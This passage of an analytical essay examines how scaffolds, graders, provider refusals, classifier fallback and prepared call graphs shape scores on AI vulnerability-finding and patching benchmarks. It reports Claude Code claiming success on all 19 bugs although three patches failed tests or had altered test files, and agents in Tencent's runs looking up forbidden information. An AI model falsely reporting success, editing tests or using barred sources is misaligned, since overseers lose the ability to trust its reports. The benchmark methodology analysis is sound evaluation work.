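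These results show no sign that FuzzingBrain suits Anthropic's models, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first on its competition list. Sonnet 4.5 did worse in FuzzingBrain than GPT-5 did, and much worse than it did in Claude Code. Tuning a scaffold on one model doesn't necessarily help that model's successors, so the bias is hard to predict from the scaffold's history. Measuring it requires running the newer models in other scaffolds and comparing the results.

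Xu and colleagues conclude that a scaffold's architecture and depth of iteration determine how reliable patching is more than model capability alone does. Their data support this for Sonnet 4.5 but not for GPT-5, and they tested only two leading models. A weaker model might have changed the results more than any scaffold did. In OpenSSF's end-to-end test, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 both ran in Claude Code with the same prompts, and Opus found and fixed 82% of the bugs while Haiku found and fixed 31%.

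Giving the model more freedom also creates new ways to fail. Claude Code reported success on all 19 bugs, but three of the patched programs failed the full tests or had altered test files. One of the bugs it failed to fix was an endless loop in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates distributed systems. Claude Code made a change, decided that it was enough and stopped. With GPT-5, FuzzingBrain's fixed workflow repaired the same bug using under 3,000 tokens, and the multi-agent system repaired it using about 586,000.

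### The gap between Tencent's system and Claude Code

On CyberGym, Tencent's Xuanwu Atuin AI system, built around a single model, GLM-5.1, reproduced 1,265 of 1,506 vulnerabilities, or 84.0%. Zhipu AI had reported 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code. The difference of 15.3 points is about 230 vulnerabilities.

In Tencent's system, a manager agent splits each task into stages, records failed theories and assigns the work to other agents. These agents get written procedures for using a debugger and for building input files layer by layer. Automatic reminders bring an agent back to its plan when it stalls or drifts. Another agent checks whether a crash matches the described bug, since an input can easily crash the program somewhere else.

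All of this plausibly helps, but other differences may account for part of the 15.3-point gain. Zhipu ran the baseline and Tencent ran its own system, so the machines and settings may have differed. Tencent gives no token count or cost. If its agents did several times as much work on each bug, part of the gain came from a bigger budget, which might have helped Claude Code too. Tencent also reran 162 attempts after infrastructure failures and 127 after agents looked up forbidden information. To isolate the scaffold's effect, one team would have to run GLM-5.1 in both systems with the same budget and the same rules for reruns.

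### CyberGym's rise from 20% to above 90%

When CyberGym appeared in June 2025, the best combinations of agent and model solved about 20% of its tasks. The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026.

By August, systems built by security companies were scoring well above the entries credited to a single model. TrendAI (2026) reported that its own system scored about four points above Sangfor AI's 93.2%, which implies a score of about 97%. Microsoft's MDASH scored 91%. Among the single-model entries, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%.

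| Date | Leading single-model entry | Leading composite system |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 17.9% (Claude Sonnet 4) | – |
| April 2026 | 83.1% (Claude Mythos Preview) | – |
| August 2026 | 84.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | about 97% (TrendAI) |

The best single-model score in this table rose by only 1.4 points between April and August 2026. The systems scored higher, which suggests that more elaborate scaffolds, more compute or additional tools could solve many of the remaining tasks.

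Subtracting one entry's score from another's doesn't show what the scaffold adds if the entries also use different models. *CyberGym Benchmark*, an unsigned wiki page, compares MDASH's score in May, 88.45%, with Mythos Preview's 83.1% and credits the difference of about five points to the scaffold. Because MDASH combines several models, the two scores aren't enough to tell whether the difference comes from the scaffold, the other models or extra computing.

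GLM-5.1 scores 84.0% in Tencent's system, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, but in Claude Code it is about 15 points behind both. A reader who looked only at the success rates might think the three models were equally good. Wang and colleagues list the agent, model and number of trials in separate columns, so a careful reader can at least see that the entries differ in more than the model.

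### What several models can do together

Single-model rankings can understate what a user could achieve by using more than one model or tool. On SEC-bench Pro's tasks from V8, Google's JavaScript engine, the best single configuration solves 32.0%, while two agents together solve 37.9%. In Xu and colleagues' patching study, Claude Code failed to repair three of the 19 bugs, and the multi-agent system with GPT-5 repaired two of those. Together, the two systems would repair 18 bugs, although the multi-agent system repaired only 13 by itself.

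The partner can also be a tool that isn't a language model, such as a fuzzer. OpenSSF ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and ordinary fuzzers separately on 304 vulnerabilities. Claude Code found 244 and the fuzzers found 80, including six that Claude Code had missed. When OpenSSF ran the two together, sharing their input files, they found 12 of the 54 vulnerabilities that both had missed.

A specialised system can also do much better than a general agent. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes the team's newer system, which uses several agents and fuzzing. The system found 36 of 40 vulnerabilities from the AIxCC final, compared with 29 for the winning team's system, 26 for Claude Code and 14 for the original FuzzingBrain. The gap between the two FuzzingBrain versions probably reflects newer models as well as a better scaffold. Even so, someone choosing a tool for their own code would learn more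 from these four totals than from a ranking of models inside the original FuzzingBrain.

Some of the benefit of combining agents comes from trying again. In OpenSSF's bug-finding test, 62.9% of Claude Code's individual trials succeeded, but it found 80.3% of the vulnerabilities at least once in three trials, a gain of 17 points from repetition with the same model. The two agents that together scored 37.9% on V8 also had at least two attempts between them, so their result should be compared with two attempts by the agent that scored 32.0% on its own. If a second attempt by that agent also brought its total to 37.9%, the second model would have added nothing beyond the extra attempt.

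The main argument for single-model runs is that only they attribute a result to a particular model. They can also help users decide which models to combine, if the organiser publishes the result for every task. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 bugs, B solves 55 and C solves 30. If A solves 50 of the bugs that B solves but only 10 of those that C solves, then A and B together cover 65 bugs, while A and C cover 80. Someone who can afford two models should choose A and C, even though C ranks last. Users couldn't work this out from one score for a system that uses all three models, because that score doesn't separate their abilities.

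This calculation assumes that the user pays for a full run of each model and that the models don't help each other. It also works better for PoVs than for patches, because when one of two PoVs crashes the program, the user knows which one worked. When two patches both pass the available tests, the user may not know which one fixes the bug, and Claude Code's three false reports of success show that the agent's own judgment isn't reliable.

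### When a score measures the model

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for reading an agent's score as evidence about its model. It writes the score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the scaffold and j the grader. A leaderboard usually fixes one scaffold and one grader, then presents the result as a property of the model.

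The scaffold may make the decisions that a test is meant to measure, and the scorer may reward something other than correct work. ComtradeBench, where an agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, had both problems, according to its own researchers. The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the answer. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scorer checked the form of the answer but not its content, so an invented set of records scored as well as the true one.

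To test each problem separately, the researchers ran seven models in the original scaffold and in one that left these decisions to the model. They scored every run with the original scorer and with one that checked the records against the true answer. In the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical data, so they tied under both scorers. When the models made the decisions, their scores from the accurate scorer ranged from 0 to 1, but the original scorer still gave credit to some answers that were entirely wrong.

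Their condition for a claim about capability is

D_claimed ⊆ D_model

where D_claimed is the set of decisions that the benchmark claims to measure, and D_model is the set that the scaffold actually leaves to the model. The scorer must also give a higher score to better work. And the decisions have to matter: different choices must lead to different results, and the models must not all choose the same thing. In one version of ComtradeBench, the models could respond to a fault by retrying or by skipping the record. They never skipped in 120 runs, so that version could show nothing about how well they choose.

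If the scaffold makes some of the decisions that an organiser claims the model makes, the organiser can hand them to the model or narrow the claim. However, a model that has to do everything can score zero even if it can do parts of the task. Llama 3.3 70B could fetch most of the records when the scaffold did the clerical work, but submitted an empty answer when it had to do everything itself. A thin scaffold such as mini-swe-agent leaves more decisions to the model, but some failures with it may likewise come from formatting or bookkeeping.

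FuzzingBrain's *Filling a Critical Gap* says the leaderboard's simplifications are meant "to focus purely on model capability". That description is too broad under Zhang and colleagues' condition. Because the scripts make most of the decisions, the score can support claims about how well a model writes inputs and patches within FuzzingBrain's procedure, but not about how well it would investigate an unfamiliar codebase.

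When the scorer is accurate but the scaffold is not controlled, Zhang and colleagues would treat a score as measuring the model and scaffold together. OpenSSF's end-to-end results and most CyberGym entries should be read the same way. TrendAI reports that about 30% of its CyberGym proofs involved no call to a language model, so using a better or worse model would not change the score on those tasks.

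## Refusals and model substitution by the provider

Even when a scaffold uses only one model, the provider that receives its requests may refuse them or pass them to a weaker model, so the organiser may not know which model did the work. Security tasks are especially prone to this because a request for a file that crashes a program looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

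When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer some requests instead. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests for misuse and redirect those that seem to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covers every kind of work. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

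Anthropic says the rerouting makes Fable 5 perform about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development. A security leaderboard's score for "Fable 5" may therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8.

### From request to score

Suppose an agent asks a model for a file that triggers the caption bug. There are four main outcomes.

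| What happens | What the scaffold receives | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers | An ordinary answer | The model's own work |
| The model declines | Ordinary text that turns down the request | A failure |
| A classifier blocks the request, with no fallback | A response marked as a refusal | A failure |
| A classifier blocks the request, with fallback on | An answer from another model | The other model's work, under the first model's name |

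According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a normal response, not an error. The response gives "refusal" as its stop reason, usually with a category such as "cyber". Evaluation software that only checks for errors would miss the refusal. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, treats a refusal by default like any other answer. The task then usually scores zero, which the institute's *Fallbacks* describes as indistinguishable from a genuine failure. An organiser can set Inspect to stop the task with an error instead.

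Fallback to another model is optional when a scaffold uses Anthropic's API. If the organiser turns it on, the response includes the name of the model that answered, so the organiser can count the substitutions. One block can affect many answers, because Anthropic normally sends later requests in the same conversation to the fallback model for about an hour. An agent might read code with the requested model for two minutes, trigger the classifier, and finish the task with the other model. If the block comes partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already written, so the answer contains text from both models.

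If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the scaffold gets the original refusal, so the benchmark score depends partly on how many requests the organiser sent at once.

The scaffold can determine whether a flagged request is refused or sent to another model. In the tests described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code automatically sent flagged requests for Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log entry. The API refused the same kind of request unless the evaluator had turned on fallback. Two benchmarks could therefore both report a score for Fable 5, even though one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the other includes refusals.

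Besides using classifiers, providers train the models themselves to decline some requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests do not measure how often Astra refuses legitimate work. A model's refusal arrives as ordinary text, so the organiser has to recognise it from the wording. In a fixed script like FuzzingBrain's, a refusal would use up one of the model's tries.

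OpenAI also makes the model refuse more kinds of cyber request on accounts it considers higher risk. Two organisers could therefore get different scores from the same model on the same tasks if OpenAI assessed their accounts differently.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* found that, for most combinations of model and scaffold, more refusals on biology tasks came from the API than from the model itself. If the same is true of security tasks, organisers can detect most refusals automatically, but the study did not test that.

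### CyberBench's scores and access labels

Vals AI's CyberBench has 60 PoV tasks and 56 patch tasks, all based on bugs that OSS-Fuzz found. In a PoV task, the agent gets the source code, the compiled fuzzing harness and some basic details, but no description of the bug, and has to write a file that crashes the program. In a patch task, it also gets a working PoV and the sanitizer's report, and has to repair the code.

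Vals AI counts refusals as failures and marks the entries that have them with an icon. Another icon marks entries in which a fallback model answered. A tooltip gives the counts and names the models that responded. The standard score includes help from other models, but readers can switch to a counterfactual score that counts every task involving a fallback as a failure. The counterfactual score is a lower limit on what the named model would have solved alone, because it might have solved some of those tasks without help.

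Counting refusals as failures, rather than allowing fallback, can greatly lower a model's score on one subject while barely changing its overall score. In Vals AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, and its rank fell from second to 94th. On the Vals Index, a broader measure, the same change lowered its score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

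Access to a model also changes its CyberBench score. These entries come from the table of 5 November 2026.

| Entry | Rank (of 48) | Score | Average time per task (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 77.98% | 12:14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 75.48% | 32:39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (CVP) | 9 | 74.58% | 23:02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 | 65.36% | 19:25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 55.36% | 18:11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 | 41.07% | 4:10 |
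| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 39.29% | 3:42 |

CVP stands for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the cyber safeguards for security professionals whose identity and work Anthropic has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three access levels. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether vulnerabilities are real. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. The CyberBench label does not show which level was used. Even approved users may have some permitted work blocked, so 74.58% may still understate what Opus 5.5 can do.

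Opus 5.5 scores 19.2 points higher with verified access than with ordinary access, which moves it from 40th place to ninth. The safeguards are the most likely reason for most of that gain, though some of it could be chance. With ordinary access, Opus 5.5 scores 10 points below the older Opus 5 and 20 below Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. Verified access narrows the gap with Haiku 5.5 to less than a point.

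The gap may come almost entirely from the PoV tasks. CyberBench's overall scores fit a plain average of the success rates on PoV and patch tasks. Opus 5.5 would get exactly its two published scores if it solved 15 PoV tasks and 48 patch tasks with ordinary access, and 37 and 49 with verified access. Other combinations also fit, so confirming this requires the separate PoV and patch tables. The pattern would be consistent with Anthropic's rules. Anthropic allows ordinary users to patch known bugs and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but warns that its classifiers may interrupt exploit validation. A PoV task requires the model to find a bug and then produce a file that proves it.

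GPT-6 Astra's low score is harder to explain. It would get exactly 41.07% by solving no PoV tasks and 46 patch tasks, but also by solving 15 PoV tasks and 32 patch tasks. Even if it solved no PoV tasks, the cause could be something other than refusals, such as a technical fault or a tendency to stop early. Its short average time is consistent with all of these. Only the refusal count for its entry could show how many of the failures were refusals.

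The AI Security Institute tested Astra without its cyber safeguards. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It noted that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. The gap between this result and Astra's CyberBench result does not measure the effect of the safeguards, because breaking into a network is a different task from writing a crashing file. Still, the institute's result makes a lack of skill a less likely explanation for Astra's place near the bottom of CyberBench.

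### Choosing which tasks to count

Suppose a model refuses 15 of a benchmark's 60 tasks and solves 30. It has solved 50% of all the tasks, or 67% of the 45 it attempted.

The higher figure estimates the model's ability on all 60 tasks only if the refused tasks were about as hard as the others. Suppose they were harder, and that the model would have solved only three of the 15 if it had tried. Its true success rate would then be 33 out of 60, or 55%. In general, if a model solves s of N tasks and refuses r, the share it would have solved without refusals lies between

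s / N and (s + r) / N

Here that means between 50% and 75%. A single figure of 67% hides how little the test has established.

Refusals are probably concentrated in certain kinds of task. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. If a benchmark mixes these tasks with simple patching, excluding refused tasks will tend to remove the harder work and raise the score. It would lower the score if a model refused mostly easy tasks.

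Leaving out refusals can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model refuses nothing and solves 36 of the 60 tasks, including 33 of the 45 that the first model attempted. By share of attempted tasks, the first model leads 67% to 60%. On the 45 tasks that both attempted, the second model leads 73% to 67%. A fair comparison must use the same tasks for both models, as with OpenSSF's fixing rates.

In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks in several fields, the evaluators looked separately at the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without any help from Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 22.8% of these tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 23.8% and Opus 4.8 solved 15.8%. This gives a better idea of how Fable 5 compares with the other two models, but only on work that Fable 5's classifiers allow.

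The best rule depends on what the reader wants to know. The fallback score in the table below is based on the assumption that another model solves eight of the 15 refused tasks.

| Rule | Score in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as failures | 50% | What does an ordinary user get from this model alone? |
| Count answers from a fallback model | 63% | What does an ordinary user get with fallback turned on? |
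| Exclude refusals | 67% | How often does the model succeed on tasks it accepts? |
| Test with verified access | needs a new run | What does an approved user get? |
| Test with safeguards off | needs a new run | What can the model do? |

If an organiser publishes the result of every task and marks refusals and fallbacks, readers can calculate the first three scores themselves. Rerunning the model with verified access gives a result closer to the model's own ability, but one that is harder for others to reproduce. Anyone checking the 74.58% for Opus 5.5 would first need Anthropic's approval. Providers can also change their classifiers at any time, so a score with safeguards on may go out of date even if the model stays the same.

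BB Arena, a benchmark of attacks on websites and APIs, leaves models that refuse often out of its ranking. *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports its results on 100 practice targets, where all agents use the same scaffold and see no source code. By 25 November 2026, BB Arena had tested 31 configurations, each one model at one effort level. It ranks 20 of them and excludes the other 11 because safety refusals stopped them on more than ten targets. A separate board reports the refusals.

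This rule keeps refusals from distorting the ranking. Of the 20 ranked entries, 19 had no refusals and GPT-5.6 Sol had one. But the rule also excludes more than a third of the configurations, so first place doesn't necessarily go to the most capable model. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Opus 5.5 is ranked.

BB Arena also marks entries that had verified cyber access, since users with ordinary accounts may not get similar results. The mark is relevant to the leader, Claude Opus 5, which solved 22 targets without a refusal even though SecurityWeek reports that the model normally blocks penetration testing.

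A refusal count of zero doesn't rule out that a model avoided tasks without explicitly refusing. Claude Haiku 5.5 has no recorded refusals on BB Arena, but it solved none of the targets and spent only two and a half minutes on each. On CyberBench it spent over half an hour per task and came sixth. It may be poor at attacking websites without seeing their code, or it may have stopped early without saying so. Telling which would require reading the transcripts.

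## Analysis and inputs prepared in advance

A model's score depends on what it receives at the start, even when it answers every request in a run. The FuzzingBrain Leaderboard gives each model the fuzzer that triggers the bug and a prepared map of the program's function calls. Although every model gets the same help, it can change the ranking if some models benefit from it more than others.

### Mapping the program

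The map is a call graph, a record of which functions call which others. FuzzingBrain builds it through static analysis, which examines code without running it.

For C projects, Sheng and colleagues first run an ordinary build while a tool called Bear records the compiler command for each source file. FuzzingBrain then reruns each command with different settings to produce LLVM bitcode, an intermediate form of the program suited to automatic analysis. It links the project's bitcode with that of one fuzzing harness, and a tool called SVF computes the call graph. FuzzingBrain lists every function the harness can reach and searches breadth-first for the call chains that lead there, trying shorter chains before longer ones. Missing header files caused many failures in the bitcode step, but the team eventually got it working for over 95% of source files in the projects it tested.

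For Java, FuzzingBrain uses CodeQL, which turns source code into a searchable database. One query finds the reachable functions and another finds the call paths. A project can have up to 100,000 pairs of fuzzer and target function, so FuzzingBrain processes them in batches of 1,000. If CodeQL fails or takes too long, FuzzingBrain uses a cruder method that matches calls to functions by class and name alone.

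Suppose the image library with the caption bug has grown, and its harness now calls a general loading function:

```
LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput -> load_image
load_image             -> read_header, read_caption, read_metadata
read_metadata          -> read_caption
save_image             -> write_caption
```

FuzzingBrain's analysis service answers three kinds of query about a graph like this.

| Query | Input | Answer |
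|---|---|---|
| Function metadata | `read_caption` | its file, line numbers, parameters and source code |
| Reachability | the harness | `load_image`, `read_header`, `read_caption`, `read_metadata` |
| Call paths | the harness and `read_caption` | harness → `load_image` → `read_caption`; harness → `load_image` → `read_metadata` → `read_caption` |

The reachability answer omits `save_image` and `write_caption`, so a model looking for a PoV can ignore them. The call paths show two ways to reach the bug, and a model that fails with an ordinary caption could try a caption inside a metadata block.

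FuzzingBrain's scripts, not the model, make most of these queries. In a full scan, the scripts fetch the reachable functions and the model ranks them. One delta-scan strategy fetches the paths to each changed function, then asks the model for an input that follows each path, one path at a time. If every attempt fails, it puts all the paths into a final prompt. The simplest delta-scan strategy uses neither reachability nor call paths, so an error in the map would not affect it. In one patching strategy, the model can ask for the source code of additional functions.

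### Limits in the data

The competition system restricted the analysis in four ways:

| Limit | C | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Call paths returned per target | 20 | 20 |
| Maximum path depth | 50 | 10 |
| Bitcode size | trimmed to about 25 MB | – |
| Time for SVF | 10 minutes, then an empty result | – |

FuzzingBrain needs a path limit because the number of paths can grow exponentially. If a program has five stages and two ways through each, there are 2⁵ = 32 paths, of which FuzzingBrain keeps 20 and drops 12. With a breadth-first search, the 20 it keeps are probably the shortest. If a bug only appears on a longer path, that path could be missing even though the function containing the bug is in the reachable list.

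The depth limit for C looks generous. *FuzzingBrain V2* describes a bug ten calls deep from the AIxCC final that only two of nine systems found. A Java bug at the same depth would be right at the limit. The team chose the lower Java limit because exploitable Java bugs in the practice rounds were usually closer to the entry point.

Trimming is riskier because removing code can also remove real calls. For large programs, FuzzingBrain also uses a quicker method that matches calls to functions by type. Such methods typically assume that a call through a function pointer could reach any function of the right type, so they tend to add calls that never happen. If SVF still runs out of time, the service returns an empty result, so an empty list of call paths can mean either that no path exists or that the analysis didn't finish.

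It isn't clear which of these limits apply to the leaderboard's stored data. FuzzingBrain lists function metadata, reachability and call paths as the contents of the JSON files, but neither that description nor the team's technical account gives the limits used to prepare them. FuzzingBrain's *Quickstart*, the guide to running the published code, doesn't mention the stored files. The team may have dropped the ten-minute timeout, since no run was waiting for the result. The service might still return only 20 paths even if a file contains more. Finding more than 20 stored paths for a single target would show that the files don't keep the path limit.

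### What advance preparation saves

If SVF ran for its full ten minutes during a leaderboard run, it would use a sixth of the hour. Preparing the analysis in advance leaves that time for finding and fixing the bug.

Preparing the analysis in advance also removes an element of chance. An analysis that normally takes nearly ten minutes might finish in one run and time out in the next because the machine was busy. One model would then get a call graph and another an empty result for the same bug. FuzzingBrain cites removing such performance variations as its reason for storing the results.

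Running the analysis once also saves the organiser computing time. If it took ten minutes for each of the 16 C challenges and five for each of the 20 Java ones, repeating it for ten models would take about 43 machine-hours instead of just over four.

### When the map is wrong

Suppose `load_image` called its readers through function pointers, and the analysis missed the call to `read_caption`. The list of reachable functions would then omit `read_caption`, which contains the bug. FuzzingBrain's full-scan strategies would not give the function to any model to rank, however good the model was at recognising buffer overflows.

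This shared error would lower some models' scores more than others. A model that would have found the bug loses the points for a PoV and probably a patch, while one that would have missed it anyway loses nothing. Gaps in the data therefore tend to bring the scores of strong and weak models closer together.

A gap in the supplied list has a different effect when the scaffold lets the model explore. One model might search the source, notice the function pointers and find `read_caption`, while another might treat the list as complete. The gap would then lower only the second model's score. That difference may matter to users, but they could not tell from a score for finding vulnerabilities that it came from how each model handled faulty data.

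Static analysis can also fail on programs whose behaviour depends on a sequence of earlier steps. One of the three hard bugs that *FuzzingBrain V2* missed involved such a sequence, which its analysis could not reconstruct. V2 uses OSS-Fuzz's built-in analysis tool, Fuzz Introspector, instead of SVF, so this failure doesn't show how many gaps the leaderboard's data contain.

Providing a correct call graph also has a drawback, because models get no credit for being able to work out the calls themselves. FuzzingBrain-Bench leaves that work to the model, since none of its three tools supports call-graph queries. Sheng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 still crashed the program in 60 of the 77 challenges. A recent model can evidently do much of this work without a prepared call graph, although the result doesn't show how many more challenges it would have solved with one.

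FuzzingBrain-Bench also denies the model access to the compiled harness, so the model cannot fuzz the graded program directly. The researchers wanted the score to reflect how well the model understood the code rather than how long it was allowed to fuzz.

### Help that requires knowing the bug

A project's maintainers could build a call graph before anyone knew of a vulnerability, but choosing the fuzzer that triggers it requires knowing at least part of the answer. If a model had to divide its hour equally among Wireshark's 141 possible fuzzers, it would have about 26 seconds for each. The leaderboard supplies the right one, which lets the model spend the whole hour on it and narrows the list of functions worth reading.

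The same help makes it harder to compare FuzzingBrain V2 with the systems from the AIxCC final. V2 found more of the C and C++ vulnerabilities than any of them, but it received the correct fuzzer and sanitizer for each one, while the competing systems had to spread their work over many combinations of the two. For example, V2 proved the integer overflow in dav1d, which the original FuzzingBrain could not have done in the final because UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer was switched off. Claude Code received help closer to V2's, since it also had the correct fuzzer and sanitizer, but it had up to two hours of human guidance per challenge as well, so its result isn't that of an unaided agent.

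The bug-introducing commit is a less obvious hint. In ordinary development, a program can check each new commit before anyone knows whether it is safe. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one use for its framework, which runs cyber reasoning systems on local machines. A developer submits a proposed change, and the system returns either a PoV or a report that it found no bug. In a delta-scan, however, FuzzingBrain's prompt includes the statement that the commit introduces a vulnerability, and one patching strategy treats every function in the commit as vulnerable. Most real commits contain no vulnerability, so a model's delta-scan score is weak evidence of how it would handle harmless ones.

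Hints can also get into the data by accident. Suppose an organiser has to trim an oversized bitcode file, knows that the bug is in `caption.c`, and keeps that file for this reason. The remaining call graph will cover the vulnerable code better than if the organiser had trimmed without using that knowledge. The competition system trimmed its files without knowing where the bugs were. An organiser who prepares data for known bugs has to either avoid using that knowledge or disclose its use.

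One check is to run the same preparation on the patched version of the program. The two sets of results should match, except for changes caused by the patch. This check would not catch an organiser who kept `caption.c` by hand in both versions, so the trimming rule also needs to be public.

### Four levels of information in CyberGym

In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues defined four levels of help given to the model and ran GPT-4.1 in the OpenHands scaffold at each one.

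| Level | Supplied besides the unpatched code | Vulnerabilities reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no information about the bug | 3.5% |
| 1 | a short description of the bug | 9.4% |
| 2 | the description and the function calls leading to a known crash | 13.1% |
| 3 | all of the above, plus the patch and the patched code | 17.1% |

The description is usually about 24 words long, while the median project has 387,491 lines of code. Providing the description nearly tripled the agent's success rate, but even with the patch, the agent failed on 83% of the tasks.

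One likely reason is that, after finding the faulty line, the agent must still build a file that passes all the earlier checks and reaches that line in the right state. At level 1, GPT-4.1 solved 43.5% of tasks whose known PoC was shorter than ten bytes, but no more than 6.4% of those with a PoC of 100 bytes or longer, which make up about two-thirds of the benchmark.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones would score much higher at every level. The top scores on level 1, the standard task, are now so high that level 0 would probably separate the best models better. But level 0 includes no description of the target bug, so an agent may find a different real bug and get no credit for it.

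Wang and colleagues produced the descriptions by having GPT-4.1 rewrite the message attached to each fix, and left out tasks whose messages contained too little information about the bug. The descriptions are therefore deliberate hints drawn from the answer, which readers can take into account when interpreting a level 1 score. However, the hints vary in strength, because some descriptions are as long as 158 words. A model's success on one task and failure on another may partly reflect how much each description revealed.

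### Why help can widen or narrow a gap

Extra information doesn't always narrow the gap between models' scores. Suppose model A's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are always twice model B's.

| Amount of help | Model B | Model A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Moderate | 40% | 57% | 17 points |
| A lot | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

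The relative ability of the two models is the same in every row. The gap is largest when the tasks are of intermediate difficulty.

BountyBench's results fit the first part of this pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested five agents on 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. When the agents had to find vulnerabilities without hints, none found more than two, and three agents tied at two. When they were given the details of each vulnerability and had to exploit it, they succeeded on between 13 and 27. The benchmark also checked success differently in the two tasks, so the added information doesn't explain the whole change. The researchers found many ties at the lower levels of information and clearer differences at the higher ones. They expect this to reverse as agents approach perfect scores at the higher levels.

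BountyBench has an intermediate level that names only the general type of weakness. With that hint, the agents together found vulnerabilities worth $10,275 in rewards, compared with $5,855 without it. Individual rewards ranged from $10 to $30,485, so one or two extra finds could account for the difference.

The eight-model test that Sheng and colleagues presented at DEF CON looks like the last row of the table. The models were given the commit, and six of them tied on PoVs. Tasks that supplied less information might have separated those six.

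### Repairing bugs with and without the commit

CRSBench has two versions of its patching task. In one, the agent receives the commit that introduced the bug, while in the other it must locate the fault in the whole project. OpenSSF reports these success rates:

| Agent and model | With the commit (618 trials) | Without it (294 trials) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 88.3% | 82.0% | 6.4 points |
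| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 85.7% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 84.0% | 3.9 points |

The last column may not measure the effect of the commit. The two sets add up to 912 trials, exactly three for each of 304 vulnerabilities, so each vulnerability seems to have been tested in only one version. The bugs without a commit may have been harder to fix.

Comparing agents within a column is safer because they faced the same bugs. With the commit, only half a point separates the three. Without it, the spread is 3.7 points, and Claude Code falls from first to last. The commit may have hidden differences between the agents. But the gap between Claude Code and Codex in the second column is only 11 of 294 trials, and repeated trials on the same bug are not independent, so chance could explain it.

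Running each agent on the same bugs with and without the commit would give a much better estimate. The commit would probably help more with PoVs than with patches, because an agent that already has a PoV can use the crash report to locate the fault, while an agent still looking for the bug would have to search the whole project without the commit.

### Corpora and faster builds

For each project, CRSBench also prepares a fuzzing corpus that has little to do with any particular bug. The corpus is a collection of inputs saved from earlier fuzzing, usually because each one exercised a different part of the program. A fuzzer can start by modifying these inputs, and a language model can use them as examples of the input format. In one CyberGym run, an agent studied a sample image from the project before writing its own malformed file.

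OpenSSF includes corpora because real projects that fuzz their code already have them. This makes the test realistic for established projects, but less so for new ones with no fuzzing history. The organiser has to make sure that the corpus doesn't contain the answer. Running every file and removing those that crash the program helps, but some of the remaining files may still be only a byte or two away from a PoV, especially if the organiser collected them after someone had found the bug.

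Chin and colleagues' framework, on which CRSBench runs, uses incremental builds to save time on patches. It compiles the project once and saves a snapshot. For each new patch, it restores the snapshot, applies the change, recompiles only the affected parts, and runs the PoV and the project's tests. The rebuild uses the processors and memory assigned to the system under test, so a system that tries many bad patches uses more of its own resources.

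If a model takes two minutes to write each patch and a full rebuild takes five, a two-hour limit allows 17 attempts. Cutting the rebuild to 30 seconds raises this to 48. According to OpenSSF, faster builds give systems more attempts within the same language-model budget. But compiling code uses no model tokens, so faster builds should mainly save time. In the patching test, Claude Code and Codex averaged about ten minutes per trial and Gemini CLI about 21. Most trials probably ended well before the two-hour limit, so the extra attempts may have had little effect on the scores, even if the faster builds made the evaluation cheaper.

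CRSBench also uses regression test selection, which runs only the tests that a change could affect. Like incremental builds, it does not reveal where the bug is. The main risk is that a faulty selection could leave out the one test that would have exposed a bad patch.

### The same models with and without the map

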